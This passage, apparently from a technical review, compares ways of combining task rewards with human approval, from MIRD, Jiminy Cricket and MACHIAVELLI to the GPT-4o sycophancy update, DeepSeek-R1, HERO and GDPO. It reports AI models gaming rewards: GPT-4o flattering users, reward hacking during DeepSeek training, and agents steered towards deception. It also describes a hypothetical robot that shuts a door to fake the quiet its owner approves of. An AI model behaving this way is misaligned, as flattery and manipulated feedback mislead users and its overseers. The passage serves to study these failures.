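Suppose the agent has dough and two rewards are equally likely. Cake is worth 3 under one and toast is worth 3 under the other, and each is worth nothing otherwise. Baking the cake has an expected value of 1.5, but it gives up a toast worth 3 in half the cases, so its impact is also about 1.5, and subtracting this leaves a total close to 0. Waiting one step has no impact and is worth about 1.47 at the discount factor of 0.98 used in the tests, so the agent waits.

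Krasheninnikov and colleagues subtract this penalty only when the agent chooses an action. If they subtracted it from the reward, the agent would avoid any plan that ended in an irreversible step. Because the penalty affects only the choice of action, the agent can make the dough and stop just before it has to decide between cake and toast. Action biasing differs from reward shaping in the same way.

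In one test, the first reward gave 3 for cake, the second gave 3 for toast, and both gave 1 for pasta. An agent that added the two rewards made cake or toast right away. An agent using MIRD made dough, which kept both options open. An agent using MIRD-IF left the flour unused, because pasta would be the best choice if the first source was wrong about cake and the second was wrong about toast. The right behaviour depends on whether one source is entirely correct or each is partly wrong, which the agent cannot tell from the two rewards.

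Another test varied the size of the conflict. One reward gave 1 for toast, and the other gave between 0.01 and 0.7 for cake. When the two were added, the agent always made toast. The larger reward had less influence on MIRD and MIRD-IF than on the other methods, but their agents sometimes did nothing. The inverse reinforcement learning step had occasionally given dough a negative reward, so the agents avoided making it.

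Vague uncertainty can also stop an agent from acting when its sources agree. When both rewards favoured cake, the agent baked one with every method except the one with bell-shaped errors, which left a probability of about 22% that cake was bad.

These results come from five runs per condition in one very small environment. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that MIRD could require too much computation in realistic settings, where each sample from the distribution would need a full round of inverse reinforcement learning. They left asking the human questions to future work, so the tests measured what the agent loses by waiting but not what it gains from an answer.

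### Games that reward immoral actions

Text adventure games provide larger tests. Their designers often gave points for actions that most people would consider wrong. For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021), a team of annotators spent six months labelling immoral actions throughout the source code of 25 such games. Even in experts' efficient solutions, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

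The agents learned from the game's points. A language model trained on people's moral judgments estimated whether each action was immoral. If the model judged an action immoral, the program either subtracted 0.5 from the action's reward or subtracted 10 from its value when the agent chose what to do. Hendrycks and colleagues call the second method policy shaping, although its formula is closer to action biasing. They also tested both methods with the annotators' own labels. In the table, immorality is the total severity of the immoral actions in an episode, and completion is the percentage of the remaining points that the agent earned.

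| Source of moral labels | Where the penalty applied | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Language model | Reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Language model | Action choice | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | Reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotators | Action choice | **0.13** | 3.52% |

The penalty on action choice reduced immorality by 39% when it used the language model. (The paper's text gives 64%, which doesn't match its own results.) The same penalty removed nearly all immoral actions when it used the annotators' labels, so the main weakness was the language model's judgment. The model was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of moral questions.

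The penalty on action choice did better than the penalty on reward with both sets of labels, but it was also much larger. At 10, it effectively banned an action, while an agent could accept the 0.5 penalty on reward if the action led to more points. A larger penalty on reward might have closed much of the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues note that penalising the reward has one advantage, because the program can assess an action using its outcome. For example, the command "pull the lever" sounds harmless even when the lever opens the floor under someone.

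The agents lost almost no points because of the moral penalties, but they completed less than 4% of the games. The experts' solutions completed all of them and had an immorality score of 14.12. An agent that got further would reach more situations where the game requires an immoral action, and would then lose points because of the penalty.

### Steering an agent after training

Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection of 134 text games, in 2023. Its labels cover the pursuit of power and harms such as deception, killing and stealing. Pan and colleagues reduced violations by subtracting a penalty from the values of harmful actions during training.

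Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to achieve this without retraining. They first trained agents on game points alone. A separate classifier for each type of violation then estimated which of the available actions would involve it. The program chose each action from a mixture of two sets of probabilities:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_agent(a) + α P_classifier(a).

At α = 0 the trained agent makes all the choices, and at α = 1 the classifier does. This resembles control sharing, except that the classifier supplies probabilities instead of a single best action.

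The table gives results for the ten games tested. Points are a percentage of those available, and violation scores are scaled so that random play scores 100. The figures are averages over the steered agents, each of which tried to avoid one type of violation.

| Agent | Points | All violations |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Trained on points only | **29.7** | 162 |
| Trained with a penalty on harmful actions | 27.7 | 106 |
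| Steered after training, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |
| Choosing by the true labels | 13.1 | **82** |

On these totals, the penalty during training gave the better trade-off, reducing violations as much as light steering did while keeping 8.5 more points. An agent penalized during training can look for other ways to earn points, whereas steering pushes a trained agent away from the only strategies it has learned.

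Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method is better than the earlier one, which is true for some of the violations they targeted. At α = 0.5, the agent steered away from deception had a deception score of 79, compared with 98 for the agent trained with a penalty. The method also lets a designer change α or the list of forbidden actions without training a new agent.

However, most of the drop in total violations probably didn't come from the classifiers' moral judgments. Mujtaba and colleagues also steered the points-only agents towards violations, to show that the method works in both directions. At α = 0.2, these agents had 19.3 points and a violation score of 108, almost the same as the agents steered away from violations. Mixing in any classifier seems to make an agent play more randomly, which reduces both points and violations. The direction of steering mattered much more for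 the targeted behaviour. At α = 0.8, the deception score was 71 for agents steered away from deception and 159 for agents steered towards it.

### Violations that do not average out

An agent that breaks few rules on average may still break many in a few episodes. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, studied this in Craftax, a survival game that gives the agent symbolic input rather than graphics or text. They wrote rules against killing harmless creatures, cutting down too much wood and attacking distant enemies, although these actions all help the agent score.

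A fixed penalty of 10 per violation lets a high score outweigh bad behaviour. An episode with 60 points and three violations is worth 30, more than an episode with 20 points and none. Singh and colleagues instead valued each episode as a whole, counting the game score only if the number of violations stayed within a budget. With a budget of one, an episode with 20 points and one violation is worth about 19, while an episode with 60 points and three violations is worth about −3.

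They compared this with three other methods: penalties that could end the episode, a range of fixed penalty weights, and a penalty that the program adjusted to keep the average number of violations within a budget. All four methods gave the same trade-off between average score and average violations. At similar average scores, they differed in the worst tenth of episodes, where agents with the per-episode budget of one averaged 1.04 violations, compared with 1.14 for the adjustable penalty and 2.20 for fixed weights.

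Option b in the earlier example shows why fixed weights have this problem. Maximizing a weighted average of the two rewards never selects b, even though it is the only option for which neither reward is negative. A designer who wants a limit to hold in every episode has to put it into the objective, because adjusting the weights cannot produce it.

All of these methods change the reward the agent learns from, so we can't tell from the results whether penalties work better when applied to the reward or to action choice. The results do show that the form of the penalty matters too. The rules were also part of the program, so no trainer could apply them inconsistently.

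### When the human signal is wrong too

Human judgment used to correct a reward can be as faulty as the reward. The MACHIAVELLI classifiers detected about 90% of violations but also raised many false alarms. By the published accuracy figures, only about one in nine actions that the killing classifier flagged involved killing. Avoiding one harm can also lead to another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games often offered deception as the alternative.

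*Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) discusses a Pac-Man agent that combines ordinary play with a policy learned from demonstrations, so that it can be set to leave the ghosts alone. The paper argues that there is no basis for calling this behaviour moral, because it does not come from a moral reward function. This objection applies to anyone who treats a low violation score as proof that an agent is ethical. A designer could reply that the agent only has to respect what the person wants, whether or not that counts as morality.

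An agent may also influence the feedback it receives. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's owner listens from another room and approves whenever the house is quiet. The robot could earn this approval by staying out of the nursery, or by going through it and shutting the door so that the owner can't hear the child. If the robot only maximises approval, it has no reason to prefer staying out.

One reply is to treat approval as evidence about what the owner wants, as inverse reward design does with the written reward. A robot that is trying to find out whether the child is asleep would then learn nothing from silence after shutting the door, provided its model includes the door's effect on sound. If the model instead assumes that silence always means the child is asleep, the robot will mistake the silence it caused for evidence of sleep.

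Using feedback only on the current action, as action biasing does, also gives the robot less reason to plan for future approval. The robot could still learn to shut the door if the owner approved soon afterwards and the program credited that approval to shutting the door.

Anyone who can replace the classifier can undo the training to avoid harm without retraining the agent. When Mujtaba and colleagues took agents trained to avoid harm and steered them towards deception, the deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than for agents trained on points alone.

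Keeping both signals provides some protection, since the agent can stop and ask when they conflict. This fails when both signals are wrong in the same way. If the programmer forgot about the child and the owner doesn't know that the child is in the nursery, both signals will favour the short route, and an agent using MIRD won't ask because they agree.

Sources that leave different things uncertain would help more. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources reduces uncertainty about the reward if each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open. It adds that most sources from the same environment leave similar uncertainty, and suggests collecting data from several environments. For example, one judgment from a house with a sleeping child might reveal how much the owner minds a child being woken, which a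 thousand more judgments from a house without children would not.

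## Reports from language-model training that mixes human approval with task rewards

Companies that train language models also combine human judgment with task rewards. After a model has learned to predict text, the developer trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers prompts, a program scores the answers, and an update makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Some scores are verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the answer, for example by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Others come from a preference model, a neural network trained on people's choices between two answers to the same prompt. It learns to give the preferred answer the higher score, using the same formula for comparisons that Ji and Chen used in their maze experiments.

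The verifiable reward corresponds to the environment reward, and the preference model corresponds to Ĥ. Developers usually train the preference model first and then freeze it, as Knox and Stone froze Ĥ in their sequential experiments.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A developer writes the verifier, and it can misjudge the answers it checks, whereas a game's score defines what counts as winning. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several verifiers on 750 answers to 250 maths problems whose solutions are hard to compare automatically. The best verifier accepted no wrong answers but rejected about a third of the right ones, and the strictest rejected 90% of the right ones, often because of their format. A reward model, here a neural network that scores maths solutions, made the opposite mistake of accepting wrong answers. At the lowest cutoff tested,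 it accepted 46% of them, along with 92% of the right ones.

An episode in language-model training is also often one answer with one reward at the end, whereas much of the earlier theory concerned rewards that add up over many steps. With a single step, the model can't repeat a loop of actions to collect praise, and a preference model that gives every answer a high score does no harm. Potential-based shaping also loses its purpose, because if the whole answer counts as one action and the final potential is zero, the bonus is −Φ(prompt) whichever answer the model gives. A preference score that changes which answer is best therefore changes the optimal policy.

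The difference between reward shaping and action biasing also largely disappears, because the value of a one-step action is its reward. The experiments that favoured action biasing therefore give developers little guidance about single answers, though they may be relevant for long tasks with many actions. For single answers, developers mainly have to decide how much weight to give approval relative to correctness.

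### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users even when they were wrong or unwise. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

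OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company believes went wrong. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of each user, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI says these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The thumbs data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

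Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Even if those tests were accurate, the changes could together favor flattery when neither did alone. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one under the old rewards, and two changes each add 0.2 to the flattering answer's score. The frank answer still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher with both.

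The problem did not show up in tests of the combined update either. Its results on standard sets of prompts looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI's user trials measure success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in them. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

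OpenAI afterwards said that it would test for sycophancy before releasing models and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models first. A few days earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would make long-term satisfaction count for more. That change may help with flattery that users later regret, but it still relies on users' approval.

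This diagnosis is OpenAI's own, and the company calls it an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish reward weights or an ablation (a comparison of otherwise identical models with and without one ingredient), so the thumbs data may have been the main cause or a minor one. It also doesn't say what the primary signal consisted of, and that signal may have included other human preferences. The case is good evidence that users' approval can conflict with what a developer intends, but weaker evidence about conflicts between approval and verifiable rewards.

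### How a slight bias grows

Flattery can become stronger during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), raters may prefer answers that affirm their views, the preference model learns to score such answers higher, and the language model then learns to produce more of them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and identifies a form of bias in raters' choices that predicts when the learned reward will favour agreement over correctness.

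A simple calculation shows how much a small bias can grow. Suppose raters see a correct answer that contradicts the user and a wrong one that agrees, and 55% of them choose the wrong one. The preference model will then score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. If the weight of this penalty is λ, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the wrong answer by

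exp(0.2 / λ).

Although the raters were almost evenly divided, a model that gave the wrong answer 10% of the time before training would give it 45% of the time with λ = 0.1 and 86% of the time with λ = 0.05.

A verifiable reward of 1 for the correct answer would easily outweigh the 0.2 and almost eliminate the wrong answer. But this only works for questions that a program can check. According to OpenAI's account, many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, where no test suite can check whether an answer is right.

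### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a more detailed account of its reward mix in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. The company trained the first, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on verifiable rewards alone, giving equal weight to a correct answer and to the required format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues did not use neural reward models in this training because they had seen language models exploit such models' errors during long runs.

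R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and had limited ability in areas such as writing. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore added example answers and further rewards. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, they wrote the reward as

Reward = Reward_reasoning + Reward_general + Reward_language.

The first two terms in this sum applied to different prompts. Rules scored answers in maths, coding and logic, while learned reward models scored answers to general questions for helpfulness or safety. No answer was scored for both correctness and approval, but the two rewards could still conflict, because training on one kind of prompt also changes how the model answers the other.

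The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that over about 700 steps of training with the helpfulness model, the helpfulness score tended to rise while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward is supposed to measure. To limit it, Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

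This reverses the order in most TAMER+RL experiments, where the human signal came first and the environment reward could later correct its mistakes. DeepSeek instead stopped training before the model could learn to exploit the preference reward much. Stopping early limits the damage from an imperfect reward model, but the final updates still reflect any bias it has.

The table compares scores before and after the final stage.

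| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general answers, judged by a language model) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (general answers, judged by a language model) | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AIME 2024 (maths, % correct) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding, % correct) | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,746 | 2,029 |

Approval rose sharply, and performance on maths and coding did not fall. But Guo and colleagues do not report results for a version of the final model trained without the preference rewards, so the table does not isolate the effect of those rewards. The first 1,300 steps, which used no preference rewards, may have produced much of the gain in programming.

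The scores for general answers are also less independent of the training than they look. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, rather than people, chose the preferred answers for the helpfulness model, using the instructions from Arena-Hard. The researchers removed unclear cases, which left 66,000 pairs. High marks on Arena-Hard therefore partly reflect training on the same instructions, although a different model marked the test. Better evidence of human approval comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for style.

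DeepSeek published an ablation of the language reward, which is the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that belong to the intended language. The ablation used a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training went on, but with it the language stayed consistent. Maths performance was about the same in both cases, and coding performance was slightly worse with the reward. Guo and colleagues kept the reward despite this because people find the output easier to read.

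A program can compute this reward just by counting words, but the reward exists only because readers want it. The helpfulness reward is supposed to represent human preferences but comes from another language model's judgments. So in practice, dividing rewards into verifiable rewards and preference models does not neatly separate what the task requires from what people want.

### Keeping preference scores within limits

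Company reports on finished models rarely isolate the effect of one way of combining rewards. Tao and colleagues did so in a controlled comparison, training a small language model on maths with both a verifier and a reward model. If the two scores are combined in the simplest way, as a weighted sum, a wrong answer can score higher than a right one when the reward model rates it highly enough. Their method, HERO, prevents this by confining the reward model's scores to a narrow range around the verifier's score.

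For each prompt, the program first separates the answers that the verifier accepts from those it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. With the range that Tao and colleagues used for easily checked problems, the rewards are

rejected answers: −0.05 + 0.1 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

accepted answers: 0.95 + 0.1 × (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

where the lowest and highest scores are those in the same set. Suppose the verifier accepts two answers with scores of 2 and 6 and rejects two with scores of 3 and 9. The accepted answers receive 0.95 and 1.05, and the rejected ones −0.05 and 0.05. The rejected answer with the score of 9 would have won under an equally weighted sum, but here it stays far below both accepted answers.

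The table gives the accuracy of models trained on 2,000 easily checked problems. The right-hand column covers the 250 problems on which Tao and colleagues had compared the checkers.

| Reward during training | Easily checked tests | Awkward answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Verifier only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Weighted sum, 10% verifier | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| Weighted sum, 50% verifier | 58.7 | 61.4 |
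| Weighted sum, 90% verifier | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without extra weight on difficult prompts | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | **62.0** | **73.2** |

The best weighted sum was hardly better than the verifier alone, whereas confining the reward model's scores helped on both sets of tests. The comparison covered only three weights, so it may understate how well a weighted sum can work. The reward model's scores could exceed 30 during training, so even with a 10% share they could outweigh the verifier unless the program rescaled them first.

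HERO's other ingredient multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a larger number when the reward model's scores for that prompt vary widely. Its benefit is doubtful. Tao and colleagues trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that DeepSeek also used. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and computes the advantage of each as

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

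Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so multiplying all of those rewards by the same number leaves the advantages unchanged. The extra weight should therefore have no effect. The gain of 3.8 points on the awkward problems is about ten answers and may be due to chance, unless the researchers used a version of GRPO without the division.

The same division weakens the limits on the reward model. If the verifier marks every answer to a prompt wrong, HERO's rewards differ by at most 0.1, but GRPO scales up these differences to the usual size. In a group of two, the answers get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if one had been right and the other wrong. The reward model therefore can't reverse the verifier's ranking of right and wrong answers, but it alone determines the advantages when the verifier gives every answer the same score.

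This helps if some of the rejected answers are right or nearly right, since the model would learn nothing from that group with the verifier alone. It is risky if all of them are wrong. In a separate test, Tao and colleagues trained a model with the reward model alone on problems that were hard to verify. The average score rose from below 5 to above 30 within 100 steps, but accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100 and close to zero at step 150. When the training problems were easy to check, accuracy rose to about 80% and stayed there.

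This result is the clearest controlled evidence here of a learned score rising while task success collapses. However, the reward model had learned to recognise correct maths, so the result doesn't measure how far human approval would mislead a model. The collapse also doesn't appear in the main results, where a model trained with the reward model alone on hard-to-verify problems scored 79.6% on the same maths test. That score presumably comes from an earlier point in training or from another run.

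HERO ranks answers by the verifier's result whenever the verifier can tell them apart. This is sensible for a maths problem with a known solution. But if the verifier checks programs with incomplete tests, a harmful program can pass, and a user's objection can then lower its reward only from 1.05 to 0.95. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' methods would instead make the agent less certain when two sources of reward conflict.

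### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO causes another problem when a developer adds several rewards together. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that different combinations of rewards can produce the same advantages. Suppose a group contains two answers, and each can earn 1 for correctness and 1 for approval. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns only the point for correctness, the totals are (0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second answer earns both points, the totals are (0, 2). The difference between the totals and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages don't change. GRPO therefore pushes the model as strongly towards an answer that satisfies both criteria as towards one that satisfies only one.

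Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group, then adds the results. It then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, which keeps their overall size stable. The table compares the two methods before this rescaling. Each pair in the first two columns gives an answer's correctness reward, then its approval reward.

| First answer | Second answer | Totals | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
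|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row the two signals conflict, and normalising them separately makes no difference. Liu and colleagues give an example with three answers, where one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1), and say that GDPO would produce non-zero advantages. Each reward does produce non-zero advantages on its own, but the two sets are equal and opposite, so they cancel when added with equal weights. The developer has to give one reward more weight to settle such a conflict, and this would also break the tie under GRPO.

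Normalising each reward separately can even create a tie between answers whose total rewards differ. Suppose a correct answer has an approval score of 0.50 and a wrong one has 0.51. Adding a correctness reward of 1 or 0 gives totals of 1.50 and 0.51, so the correct answer is well ahead. But in a group of two, GDPO turns any difference in a reward into the same pair of advantages, so the gap of 0.01 in approval cancels the gap of 1 in correctness. This matters less for the rewards that Liu and colleagues mainly had in mind, such as whether an answer has the right format, than it would for the finely graded scores of a preference model.

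GDPO did better than GRPO in all three areas tested: software tool use, maths and coding. In tool use, a small language model trained with GDPO scored higher for both correctness and format over five runs. In maths, correctness began to decline after about 400 steps with GRPO but kept improving with GDPO. On maths competition problems, accuracy with GDPO was up to 6.3% higher for one model and 2.3% higher for another.

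GDPO better preserves the differences between answers, but it may also have outperformed GRPO because it gave format much more influence. In the tool task, the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness dominated the simple sum, whereas GDPO normalised the two rewards separately. A GRPO run with a larger weight on format would help to distinguish the two explanations. Liu and colleagues tested GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages, and it matched GDPO's gains in correctness but failed to learn the format.

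Other researchers soon adopted the method. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information, and *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that improve prompts for image generators. In APE, a vision-language model can supply several of the scores, and these scores are closer to learned approval than a format check is.

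Weights remain hard to set under either method. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, a model often concentrates on the easy one even if the developer gives the harder one more weight. They had more success with a conditional reward, which gives the easier reward only if the harder one reaches a threshold. If the approval reward depends on correctness in this way, the model gets no reward for flattering the user with a wrong answer. But if the verifier wrongly rejects a right answer, the model loses the approval reward too.
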